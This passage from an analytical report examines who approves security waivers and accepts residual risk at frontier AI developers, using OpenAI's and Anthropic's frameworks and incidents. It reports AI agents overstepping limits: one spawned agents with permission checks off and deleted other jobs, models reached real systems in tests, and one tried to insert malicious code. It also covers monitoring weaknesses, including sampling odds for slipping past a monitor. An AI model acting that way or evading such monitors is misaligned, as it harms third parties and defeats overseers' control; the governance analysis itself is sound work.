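OpenAI is more explicit in its Preparedness Framework, last revised in April 2025. A Safety Advisory Group reviews what a model can do and whether its safeguards are sufficient, then makes a recommendation. The group consists of internal safety leaders from several teams, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or their designee, makes all final decisions, "including accepting any residual risks".

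This language is close to that of federal authorization, but the role is less constrained. Unlike an authorizing official, OpenAI's chief executive can delegate risk acceptance to anyone and can decide without the advisory group. Under the framework, the group explicitly has no power to "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. Members can still give frank advice, but it takes more courage when leadership controls their reappointment.

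The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees all this and can review decisions and demand reports. The board may reverse a decision or order a different course. In 2024, OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* announced that the committee would be independent of management, with the computer scientist Zico Kolter as chair and Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency, among its members. The committee now sits under the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

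Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's corporate restructuring, writes that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval over the company's actions, including the power to halt a release. Given the campaign's opposition, "supposedly" is probably meant as criticism. Even if the right is as strong as described, a power over releases doesn't obviously cover a storage fault on a training cluster.

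OpenAI has also planned a Frontier Risk Council, which Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, describes as an advisory group that would have experienced cyber defenders work closely with the company's teams. The council's name may suggest that it could approve waivers, but an advisory role does not imply that authority.

### Where a missing control fits at OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists security controls that the company says it "will require" for models with High capability, its label for models that could significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. These controls include strict limits on access, round-the-clock monitoring and independent audits. But the list appears in an appendix of "illustrative" examples, and access to a model only "may require additional approvals", so a lawyer could argue that the faulty cluster complies. The framework has no procedure for granting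 an exception to any of the listed controls.

OpenAI's framework requires a High model to have sufficient safeguards before deployment. Only a model with Critical capability, meaning it could open up entirely new routes to severe harm, must also have them during development. As written, the framework could therefore leave the weights of a High model on the faulty cluster for months of training before anyone had to make a decision under it.

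That exemption no longer covers OpenAI's most powerful systems. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. The announcement still linked to the 2025 framework. Two weeks earlier, the company had said it was rewriting that framework because it no longer fitted the systems under development (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI does not appear to have published a successor by the time it classified Astra. The company had not promised to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but in 2025 it wrote that it expected to, so the 2025 text was plainly not meant to govern a model like Astra for long.

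### What OpenAI's risk acceptance determination involves

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026. It is the company's official safety framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and a public summary of the one it keeps under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, so both frameworks apply.

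The newer document includes a "systemic risk acceptance determination", which sounds like what a waiver would need. OpenAI first runs automated tests that estimate whether a model has reached a new tier of risk in areas such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and adds evidence from outside experts or human attempts to misuse the model. It then considers the scale and probability of the remaining harm and whether the safeguards are sufficient, and leaves a safety margin. For example, it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had. If the remaining risk is acceptable, OpenAI may approve the model for continued development, internal use or deployment, but if the risk is too high, it does not deploy the model without further safeguards.

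OpenAI must also write down why it considers the risk acceptable, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". This requirement could connect the broad decision to individual controls. For an imaginary model, part of the justification might read: "Theft of the weights is unlikely because two people must approve any access to them, and every cluster restricts outbound traffic. This justification fails if either control is missing on any cluster that holds the weights." Whoever signed the waiver for the new cluster would then know that the approval of the whole model needed review. OpenAI doesn't have to be this specific, though, and a condition such as "a significant change in the security environment" would be much less useful.

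The acceptance stays in force when one of these conditions occurs. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI commits to doing a new assessment and updating its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for acceptance has been "materially undermined". It will also consider every six months whether its most capable models need an updated report. Neither commitment requires OpenAI to stop running the model in the meantime. The invented waiver W-07 was stricter, because outbound traffic stopped on 1 March unless somebody acted.

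The framework names no individual who makes the determination. It gives legal responsibility to two companies in the OpenAI group, one for California and one for Europe, and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for who decides on deployment. The chief executive or a designee therefore still signs. The framework mentions the CISO only as one of several people, including the general counsel and the chief compliance officer, who may propose changes to the document.

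The determination covers theft, since OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes severe harm from the "storage" of a model. But the risk tiers describe only what a model can do, not how easily someone could steal it. A faulty storage system would affect the determination only if the people judging whether the safeguards were sufficient happened to know about it.

The part of the document most relevant to this kind of gap may be its description of OpenAI's security, which lists "multi-party approval" among the measures protecting unreleased weights. California's law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If OpenAI had a cluster like the invented one, waiving two-person approval might therefore contradict a public statement with legal force, and the general counsel would have good reason to insist on seeing the waiver first. Under the framework, OpenAI will also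 draft and carry out a remediation plan if it doesn't adhere to the European code. That plan resembles the dated list of repairs that federal agencies keep, but it assumes that the company will fix the problem, and it doesn't specify who accepts the risk until then.

### Can OpenAI's chief executive override everyone?

Coggins, Saeri, Daniell and colleagues (2025) think that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leaves the chief executive free to accept the risk of stolen model weights. Their paper, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, uses affordance theory, which studies how an object's design influences what people do with it. They examined which actions the framework demands, requests, encourages, discourages, refuses or allows, and concluded that it allows the chief executive to deploy systems with very dangerous capabilities.

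The text largely supports them. The chief executive makes the final decisions, may accept "any" residual risk, and appoints the people who might object. The requirement that High models "must" have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk before deployment limits the chief executive less than it seems to, because the advisory group assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient but the chief executive decides what to do with the assessment. An executive who wanted to go ahead would only have to disagree with the group about whether the safeguards were sufficient.

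The board's power to reverse the chief executive's decision is a stronger objection to the paper's conclusion, because it constrains a chief executive who expects the board to use it. OpenAI has also committed to documenting the advisory group's reasoning, giving employees a summary of its recommendation on request (with limits for very sensitive information), and publishing its own reasons for major deployments. A chief executive who overruled the group would be unlikely to keep that secret from staff. So the paper is right that no one in management can stop the chief executive, but this doesn't extend to the board.

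For stolen weights, though, the paper's conclusion is nearly right even with the board included. Directors can reverse a model's release by taking it offline, but withdrawing a waiver does not recover weights that an intruder has already stolen through the gap. The board's power would matter only if someone told the directors before the weights went onto the cluster, and the framework does not require that.

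This kind of analysis shows what a document permits, which may differ a lot from what people do. A chief executive might ignore strict rules, or might be cautious even without them.

### Four other developers

The other four companies assign responsibility in less detail. The table uses the 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (a different document from OpenAI's) and xAI's *Risk Management Framework*. Companies revise these documents often, so later versions may assign some roles differently.

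| Developer | Who proposes | Who decides on a model's risk | Who oversees | Who else can veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal experts draft the Risk Report | Chief executive and RSO | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Both bodies, if marginal risk plays a major role |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designee | Board's Safety and Security Committee | The board, by reversing a decision |
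| Google DeepMind | Teams that prepare the safety case and response plan | A suitable corporate governance body, with several councils as examples | Its AGI Safety Council reviews how the framework works | Nobody named |
| Meta | Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed | A "leadership team" | Nobody named | Nobody named |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model and recommend deployment | Executive officers for AI governance, or their delegates | The board and internal audit, through ordinary company procedures | Nobody named |
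| xAI | "Risk owners" for areas such as cyberattacks | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nobody named |

Microsoft's executive officers must judge, among other things, whether a model's marginal benefits outweigh its residual risk, so they are accepting risk in the full sense. Microsoft, like OpenAI, allows the decision to be delegated. Meta's "leadership team" could include almost any senior employee. Google DeepMind names its councils but does not specify which one decides in a given case, and a group decision also makes it harder to identify the person responsible afterwards.

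xAI's "risk owners" have less authority than the usual meaning of the term suggests. The company describes them as responsible for mitigating risks and does not say that they may accept one.

An empty cell means that an outsider can't tell who would have signed the risk acceptance, not that the company has no rule. Microsoft and Google, for example, have run large security departments for decades and almost certainly have an internal procedure for exceptions.

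### Someone probably signs already

Decent indirect evidence suggests that the leading AI developers have people who accept individual security risks. OpenAI lists ISO 27001 certification among its security measures. The standard requires risk owners to accept residual security risks, so if the certification is sound, risk owners at OpenAI have accepted some. Anthropic disclosed open exceptions in 2025, which implies that someone there was at least tracking them.

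Who these people are is much less certain. The CISO is a likely guess, since CISOs accept such risks at many companies. ISO 27001 leaves the choice to the company, though, and a large one might have dozens of risk owners with different limits on what each may accept. The public documents are consistent with either a careful procedure that ends with the chief executive or an infrastructure manager closing a ticket.

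### Separating the person who owns the risk from the person who checks it

A developer with no designated signatory for risk acceptances could start with the *three lines* model that banks and other large companies use. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) adapts it to AI companies. The first line is the managers and staff who do the work and own its risks, here the researchers and engineers. The second line, which usually includes the risk and compliance departments, helps the first manage those risks and challenges its decisions. The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board.

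Under this model, the person who wants the cluster should in some sense own the risk. The argument for this is the same as for letting a federal mission owner authorize a system, though it seems backwards after the Social Security and NASA cases. The model addresses the conflict of interest by having independent people check the owner's decisions. It fails if those people can only advise, a point critics have made about banks that had all three lines in 2008 and still collapsed.

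Schuett makes a separate case for the third line in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024). Internal auditors are employees, but they answer to the board instead of senior management. He argues that they could find risk practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the company's risks, and be a contact for whistleblowers. He concedes that auditors add friction, that senior management can capture them, and that their usefulness depends on how well they can spot bad practices.

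Internal auditors should not sign waivers, because an auditor who had approved waiver W-07 would later have to assess their own decision. They are more useful checking whether the analyst looks at the outbound traffic every morning, and telling the board if she doesn't.

### Weighing the candidates

That leaves five plausible signatories. None of them is good on every count.

| Candidate | Knowledge of the gap | Power over money and schedule | Independence from the project | Main conflict of interest |
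|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISO | Best | Limited | Moderate | May be excusing her own team's late work |
| Chief executive | Second-hand | Complete | Very low | Gains most from an early start |
| Safety officer | Strong on the model, weaker on networks | Varies | Depends on other duties | May have to rule on complaints about the waiver |
| Chief risk officer | Good across the whole register | Limited | Fairly high | Usually owes the job to the chief executive |
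| Board committee | Thin, and dependent on management | Can direct the chief executive | Highest | Would be overseeing its own decision |

The CISO understands best how a thief would use the gap. She can tell whether an alert is an adequate substitute for a second approver, and she has a useful incentive because a theft would embarrass her. But she usually lacks the authority to pay for the most expensive controls. OpenAI's new monitoring of its models adds roughly 20% to the computing they need, according to Constantin. A control like that would add $20 million to a $100 million training run, and few CISOs can spend that much on their own authority. If the company won't pay for a control, the CISO who signs the waiver is only recording someone else's decision. She may also be responsible for the missing control, as OPM's chief information officer was for the overdue authorizations she extended.

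The chief executive has none of these problems. He can pay for the control, delay the run, or tell the research team to use another cluster, so if he accepts the risk, he does so by choice. This is the best argument for how OpenAI assigns residual risk. But he knows about the switches only from a summary, and no one in the company is under more pressure to release the next model.

At least for controls against insiders, such as two-person approval, the chief executive's signature alone shouldn't be enough for a waiver. A chief executive who can waive two-person approval alone is not really subject to it, because he could order administrators to copy the weights for an improper purpose and then sign the waiver that permits it. Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate most AI research, developers should prevent even their own chief executives from getting around the rules for internal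 use of the models.

A safety officer such as Anthropic's RSO knows what the model could do in the wrong hands, so she can judge well how much harm a theft would cause. Judging whether a cap on outbound data would prevent the theft takes different expertise. The RSO also interprets the policy and receives reports of non-compliance, so if she had approved the waiver, a complaint about it would be a complaint about her own conduct. Anthropic has a general provision for such conflicts, which sends reports about the RSO's conduct to at least one board member. The role works better the further it is from research, so there is reason to worry about giving it to a chief science officer, however conscientious.

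Anthropic's policy doesn't mention a chief risk officer, and neither does OpenAI's list of people who may propose changes to its governance framework. Banks commonly have one, and the European code of practice gives the post as an example of an executive who monitors systemic risk without also running research or product development. A chief risk officer would have the great advantage of seeing the whole register. Even without technical knowledge, she could have caught the clash between W-03 and W-07 by reading the column on what each substitute depends on. But she would have little power over budgets, and a chief executive who found her difficult could probably replace her.

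A board committee is the most independent of the five, and its members can have relevant expertise. Someone who has run the National Security Agency presumably knows more about how states steal information than most CISOs do. But boards often meet only every few months, so a 90-day waiver could begin and end between two meetings. Directors also depend on management for information. Jesse Moore and Lawrence Mulloy both worked full time for NASA, yet Moore didn't know about Mulloy's six waivers. If the committee approved waivers routinely, it would also lose much of its ability to criticise them.

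### Dividing the decision

Requiring more than one person to make the decision would partly offset these weaknesses. At the hypothetical developer, the CISO could accept the risk alone if a gap would not let anyone copy a complete model. If it would, the chief executive could accept the risk, but only if the CISO had written the technical assessment and the chief risk officer or safety officer agreed. That officer's refusal would have to be binding, or the officer would have no more power to block the decision than OpenAI's advisory group, which has none. The board committee could receive each of these waivers within a few days and approve any renewal itself.

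Under such a rule, W-03 would have needed the chief executive's approval in November, because it let any of six administrators copy the weights alone. W-07 would have needed his approval in December, and the chief risk officer should have refused to agree until W-03 had a substitute that didn't depend on the cap.

Requiring three signatures causes delay, which may tempt engineers to decide that there is no gap to report. Federal agencies seem to have found it easier to reclassify their AI systems than to ask for waivers. A developer could reduce the temptation by promising an answer within two working days and by letting the CISO, rather than the team that wants the cluster, judge whether a gap exposes a whole model. It would also have to protect the officer with the veto, most simply by requiring the board's consent before the chief executive can dismiss her.

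## How have AI developers handled known gaps in practice?

No frontier AI developer appears to have published an individual waiver for a control that protects its model weights. The public evidence, most of it from Anthropic, concerns other safeguards, such as filters against misuse, or describes weight security only in general terms. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Anthropic's long list of failures is therefore poor evidence that it is worse at security than its competitors, who may have had similar failures.

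A developer can operate with a gap without anyone formally accepting the risk, because its staff may not have noticed the gap or may disagree with critics about whether the rule covers it. A developer that does notice a gap can also stop the affected work. All three situations have occurred at AI companies since 2025, and the unnoticed gaps are the best documented.

### Eleven months without bioweapon filters

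Anthropic runs *blocking classifiers*, programs that check conversations with a model and stop those that could help someone build a biological weapon. It first deployed models with these safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, disclosed that until April 2026 the classifiers had not run on any traffic from the company's human feedback platforms, which contractors use to talk to models and rate their answers.

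According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted them, and Anthropic wrote that many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it worries about. Before April 2026, an attacker could probably have gained access by taking a job with a vendor.

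The cause was a software flag meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have blocked. If the record had kept running, someone reading it would probably have asked within weeks why suspicious conversations were going through. Instead, the only way to find those conversations was to go back to the raw transcripts.

There is no sign that anyone approved this situation. Neither The Next Web nor ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the document, mentions an approval. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the problem after publishing its previous Risk Report in February. That report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), listed real-time classifiers among the protections in place and rated the risk from known kinds of chemical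 and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". Anthropic now writes that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It can hardly have accepted a risk on platforms it had left out of the assessment, so the gap almost certainly went unnoticed. Someone may well have approved the flag for its original internal purpose, but that approval would not have covered 50,000 contractors.

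Anthropic already had a process for exempting some users from the classifiers, in which staff manually check the legitimacy of the user's organisation, its compliance with Anthropic's policies and its information security. A vetted biologist and a feedback contractor could both use a model without these classifiers, but Anthropic had approved this only for the biologist. These exemptions are the clearest public example of an AI developer approving the absence of a named safeguard. They are not quite waivers, because Anthropic's published protections allow for them and so no requirement goes unmet.

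After finding the gap, Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message people sent during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from *red-teaming*, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with possible dual uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

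Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. The argument, as ai.rud.is explains it, is that an attacker would need repeated help over weeks. This is mostly convincing, but the 50,000 people had 133 million exchanges, an average of 2,660 each, so a patient contractor could have spread the same questions over many short conversations. The result also depends on how well Sonnet 5 recognises dangerous content, since staff read only 92 transcripts themselves.

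Anthropic has since raised its rating of the February risk from very low to low. It also wrote, rightly, that the discovery makes it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about.

### What the case means for model weights

The classifiers guard against misuse of a model through Anthropic's own systems. They would not stop a thief from copying the weights, which Anthropic protects with different controls. The case therefore provides no direct evidence about how Anthropic handles a missing weight-security control or who would sign off on one.

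This case shows that a safeguard can be missing for eleven months, on a very large amount of traffic, while the company publicly lists it as in place. A waiver register would not have helped, because somebody has to know about a gap before they can enter it. Regular tests of the control might have helped. For example, an engineer could send a harmless test message from every platform each week and check that the classifier blocks it. To test two-person approval, one administrator could try to copy a dummy file alone.

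Anthropic could also investigate this gap afterwards because it still had the transcripts. If a misplaced flag had instead removed the cap on outbound data from a training cluster and stopped the traffic logs, investigators might have had nothing to examine.

### A stolen key and an unlogged agent

Anthropic disclosed another failure on its contractor platforms. In April 2026, after a tip from an outsider, it discovered that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software use a model. They used the key for work outside their assignments and could reach models including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable.

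Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. Nobody took model weights or customer data. But the route had been open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview had been accessible through it for about two of them. The fast response was enough here because closing the route ended the contractors' access, though it would have done very little if they had been copying weights.

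The August report also describes an incident with an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself using software tools. As ai.rud.is recounts it, an employee gave the agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led it to start more agents with permission checks turned off. Anthropic was not logging this employee's use of AI, and its automated monitoring did not cover the agents. One of them deleted many other jobs on the cluster, which is how people found out. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

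It seems that nobody noticed the lack of oversight until the jobs disappeared. The instruction to skip permission checks is a slightly different problem, because somebody wrote it, presumably for a good reason, and nobody had reviewed it since. It worked like a waiver with no expiry date, much like the space shuttle waivers that NASA left unreviewed for ten years. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the bypass. The company now knows that its monitoring after the fact still does not cover every employee or all use on sensitive clusters.

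### Weaknesses that Anthropic knows about

Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI use has other known limits. It examines much of the traffic from common coding tools but samples only 0.2% of some other internal traffic in which models use tools. According to ai.rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating all happened in traffic sampled at this rate. If the sampling is random, the chance of missing all of an agent's first 350 requests is

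0.998^350 ≈ 0.50,

so an agent could make about 350 requests before the sampling had an even chance of picking up any of them. Other monitors might catch it sooner.

A researcher from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, spent three weeks in February and March trying to defeat Anthropic's monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. The commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes Anthropic as saying that none was "as severe as the ones we were already aware of". This means that Anthropic already knew of worse weaknesses and had kept the system running. The public version of the report leaves out the details, including some simple ways to disable the monitoring.

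The approval of Anthropic's Risk Reports is probably the closest thing in the public record to a signed acceptance of known control gaps. The company's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report, so their approval presumably covers the weaknesses in the full version. Continuing despite those weaknesses may have been sensible, since imperfect monitoring is better than none. But they approved a 186-page assessment of the company's overall risk, and nothing public shows that either of them considered a particular weakness, chose a substitute control and set a date for fixing it.

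Anthropic's mechanism for keeping certain data out of model training failed repeatedly for a collection of alignment research documents. Anthropic published this criticism in a review that it had asked its model Claude Mythos 5 to write. The review described the relevant section as "more reassuring than the full record supports", and Anthropic called the criticisms fair. After the first failure, somebody at the company presumably knew that the mechanism was unreliable. The published accounts don't make clear whether anyone decided to keep relying on it or whether each team thought the last repair had worked.

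The same review objected that Anthropic had entirely redacted one incident that it could have described in general terms. The public list of failures is therefore incomplete even for the developer that discloses the most.

### Ten controls and six hidden caveats

The August report has an appendix on weight security. According to ai.rud.is, it defines the protection as covering attacks by cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It excludes sophisticated insiders and nation-states that use chains of previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic writes that no frontier developer, itself included, is currently secure against the excluded attackers.

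Anthropic needs no waiver for this because it is a limit on the standard's scope. For the whole industry, Anthropic makes a more demanding recommendation of security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 once models can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. At that point, it plans to protect its own models against a wider set of threats, with protections at least as strong as ASL-3. According to The Next Web, Anthropic judges that its models have not reached that threshold.

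The appendix names ten controls. Several limit who can reach the weights and from where: two-person approval, hardware security keys, authorised devices, hourly re-authentication for powerful cloud accounts, and a rule that blocks sensitive operations from unapproved network locations. Others restrict what software can run and where the weights can be stored, divide the network, and limit how fast data can leave. The last is central monitoring for unusual activity.

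Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten but redacted them and did not identify which six. A caveat might describe an open waiver, a technical limit, or a cloud provider whose systems work differently. Redacting the details is reasonable because a thief could use them, but readers can't tell whether two-person approval and the cap on outbound data, which are both on the list, both have caveats. In the invented register, waiving those two together was dangerous because each backed up the other.

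People inside the company can check more than outsiders can. Since July 2026, Anthropic has promised to disclose the existence of every redaction in the public version and to give the unredacted report to at least 200 employees. That is a larger audience than most companies' waivers get, although being able to read about a caveat does not give employees the authority to object to it.

Anthropic also expects protecting its weights to get harder. It keeps adding computing from providers whose security varies, and its models' capabilities are improving faster than its defences. Stricter customer checks and better defences against copying a model through its answers also make stealing the weights more attractive, because they close off easier ways of getting the same abilities. Someone who accepted a weight-security gap in the spring would therefore have reason to review it by autumn, even if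 the gap itself had not changed.

### Do Anthropic's reporting duties work as a waiver log?

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a missing safeguard might appear as a deviation listed in a Risk Report or in a staff report of a possible breach. Anthropic must list deviations, including temporary ones, and explain what they meant for the overall risk. Staff who report a possible breach can choose who receives the report, including at least one executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic must record the report and its findings.

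| Question about a gap | Deviations in Risk Reports | Noncompliance reports |
|---|---|---|
| When does it enter the record? | Usually in the next Risk Report | When a member of staff reports it |
| Which gaps count? | Noteworthy departures from the last report | Possible breaches of the policy |
| Must the record name an approver? | No | No |
| Must it set an end date? | No | No, but Anthropic must take corrective action if it confirms a breach |
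| Who learns of it? | The public, with redactions | The board every quarter, and the public if Anthropic chooses |

Neither of Anthropic's records works as a waiver log, because both can begin after the gap has opened and neither requires anyone to approve it. A waiver log is useful because someone has to make an entry before the work goes ahead, while a signer can still refuse.

Readers learned about the classifier gap in August 2026, about fifteen months after it began and four months after it ended. Some of that delay came from Anthropic not noticing the gap, which no reporting rule could have prevented. Once Anthropic knew, waiting for the next Risk Report was consistent with its policy.

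The policy describes the staff channel as a process for Anthropic staff, so contractors employed by vendors apparently could not use it. Yet the people talking to models without the filters were the most likely to see answers that a filter should have stopped. An outside tip exposed the stolen API key, which suggests that extending the channel to vendors' employees would be worthwhile.

Anthropic's duty to track noteworthy deviations implies that someone there keeps a list. The company could make that list more like a waiver log by recording who approved each deviation and when the approval expires.

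### Do cloud providers' staff count as insiders?

Critics have also claimed that Anthropic was probably not meeting its weight-security standard. The debate took place in an online forum after Anthropic narrowed the standard in May 2025, while version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy was in force. An Anthropic employee replied there, but he gave his own understanding, not an official ruling.

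The critic noted that Anthropic runs its models on machines owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that some of those companies' employees and executives can get physical access to the machines. Anthropic's standard required strong protection against corporate espionage, and these companies build their own AI models. The critic thought a moderately skilled team with unlimited physical access to a typical rack could read the weights in unencrypted form. If so, Anthropic had left out a group of attackers that its standard covered.

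The best defence of Anthropic in the standard's text is the exclusion for sophisticated insiders, which depended on access to "systems that process model weights". A data centre employee arguably has such access, in which case the standard did not cover the employee and Anthropic had not breached it.

The critic answered that an ordinary reader would take "insider" to mean Anthropic's own staff. The policy discussed internal employees under that heading. It covered partners' data centres separately and required Anthropic to document how models there would meet the standard. He estimated that the broader definition would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas outside readers had expected 50 to 100.

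The Anthropic employee did not rely on the broad definition. He had understood sophisticated insiders to be people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and he didn't know why the policy referred to systems instead. On his reading, the standard covers attacks by cloud staff who can reach the machines but have no authorisation. He had the impression that Anthropic was well protected against them, but said that the judgement wasn't his to make and that he didn't know all the details of the partners' controls.

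This reply rules out the easiest defence, so the dispute now depends on whether cloud staff could actually extract the weights. Another participant pointed to Amazon's Nitro System, which Amazon designed so that none of its staff, however senior, can access customers' data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine Amazon's claims. The critic replied that attackers with unrestricted physical access have a long history of defeating hardware protections. He also argued that Anthropic's own paper on what a secure data centre would need implies that current ones fall short.

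The charge that Anthropic breached its standard is plausible, but neither side proved its case. The review of Nitro is better evidence than a general suspicion about hardware, but it covers only one provider's system and may not show what a team could do with a machine it had taken apart. The critic called his view a best guess and later conceded that the number of worrying people might be in the tens.

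The public record shows a dispute over how to read a rule, but no sign that anyone accepted the risk in writing. A waiver stating what each provider's staff could do to the machines would have made the argument much shorter. Even a one-page ruling from the Responsible Scaling Officer on the meaning of "insider" would have made clear which attackers Anthropic claimed to stop.

### Stopping the work

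In August 2026, OpenAI paused any internal work on its Astra model that fell short of strengthened security requirements. This was a partial refusal to proceed, because it applied only to that work. The obvious way to resume was to meet the requirements.

OpenAI seems to have acted before its Preparedness Framework clearly required it to, because it did not formally classify Astra as Critical until 1 September. It may already have been treating the model as Critical as a precaution. Under the framework, the chief executive or a designee would have made the final decision.

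The strictness of the pause depends on whether teams could get exceptions, which the chief executive's power to accept residual risk is broad enough to allow. OpenAI does not appear to have published how many exceptions teams requested or received. If it granted none, the pause would be strong evidence that the company can enforce a security requirement against its own researchers. Any exceptions it did grant would be the waivers that outsiders most want to see.

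That summer, Anthropic also paused its higher-risk *reinforcement learning environments*, the simulated tasks on which a model practises during training, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026). The post followed incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests.

Anthropic intentionally ran the models in those tests without their cybersecurity safeguards to measure what they could do. This was reasonable as long as the models could not reach the internet, so the isolation of the test environment was in effect the compensating control. A misconfiguration in an outside company's environment broke that isolation. According to thezvi, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and Anthropic noticed only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. Whoever approved running the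 models without safeguards was relying on isolation that nobody had tested well enough.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately removed both protections when it ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 and other models with their usual safeguards off and gave them internet access. In 10 of 122 runs of one challenge, models acted against real targets, and one model tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project. Someone must have decided to allow this combination, but the public accounts do not identify who accepted the risk to third parties.

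Anthropic had also held back Mythos 5 from general release until stronger safeguards were ready. It then released Fable 5, which has the same weights but broader blocking classifiers, and kept Mythos 5 for invited users. This is probably the clearest refusal of the group, because the release depended on finishing the missing safeguard.

These refusals are encouraging, but they don't show how often developers stop when they find a gap, because a company looks responsible when it announces a pause and has little reason to disclose that it carried on.

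## How does a waiver differ from an escape clause in a safety framework?

A developer that wants to continue without a required control has three ways to make that permissible. It can waive the control for one system, invoke a clause in its safety framework that relaxes the commitment, or amend the standard so that it no longer requires the control. None of these changes the machines themselves, so on the invented cluster, six administrators can each still copy the weights alone.

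Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2, which applied from May 2025 until February 2026, contained versions of all three. Its closest equivalent to a waiver was a provision for *interim measures*. If a model needed the ASL-3 protections and Anthropic could not put them in place at once, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve quicker or simpler substitutes that gave the same level of assurance. Anthropic's example was storing the weights on an isolated network used for nothing else. The two officers had to share their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If no substitute was good enough, Anthropic promised to delete the weights. The provision was stricter than most waivers because it did not let the two officers accept extra risk, but it had no end date. Version 3.0 of the policy has no equivalent.

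The escape clause, in a footnote, covered the possibility that another developer would pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" in that case, because its own addition to the danger would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

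The ordinary procedure for amending the policy ended with the board's approval and publication of the new text. The escape clause was a footnote to this procedure, so Anthropic probably expected to lower its safeguards by amending the policy and to cite the clause as its reason.

| | Waiver | Escape clause | Amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A named control is missing | A rival has been less careful | Any reason that persuades the approvers |
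| Scope | One control, usually on one system | A capability area or a set of safeguards | Everything the standard covers |
| Signatory | A named person, such as the CISO | At OpenAI, apparently the chief executive or a designee; at Anthropic under version 2.2, probably the board | At Anthropic, the board; at OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee |
| Expiry | Usually a fixed date | None stated | None |
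| Disclosure | Usually internal | OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly | The new text is public, but any gap behind it may not be |
| Does the original requirement survive? | Yes | In weakened form | No |

The engineers must still provide a working approval step under a waiver, but an amendment removes that obligation, so they weigh the repair against all their other work.

Most organisations outside AI have less choice. Banks and shops can't rewrite New York's cybersecurity rule or the card industry's standard, respectively. An AI developer with a voluntary framework writes its own rules, judges its own compliance and can change the rules, within the limits that laws such as California's now set. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee both accepts residual risks and decides on changes to the framework after the Safety Advisory Group has reviewed them, so that person has no procedural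 reason to prefer a narrow, temporary waiver to changing the framework.

### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out its escape clause in more detail than Anthropic did. The clause applies if another company develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI reasons that such a system would raise the risk to everyone and limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. Once it has "rigorously" confirmed the facts, it could adjust the safeguards that it requires in that capability area, but only if:

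- it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage;
- it publicly acknowledges the adjustment;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back up that claim.

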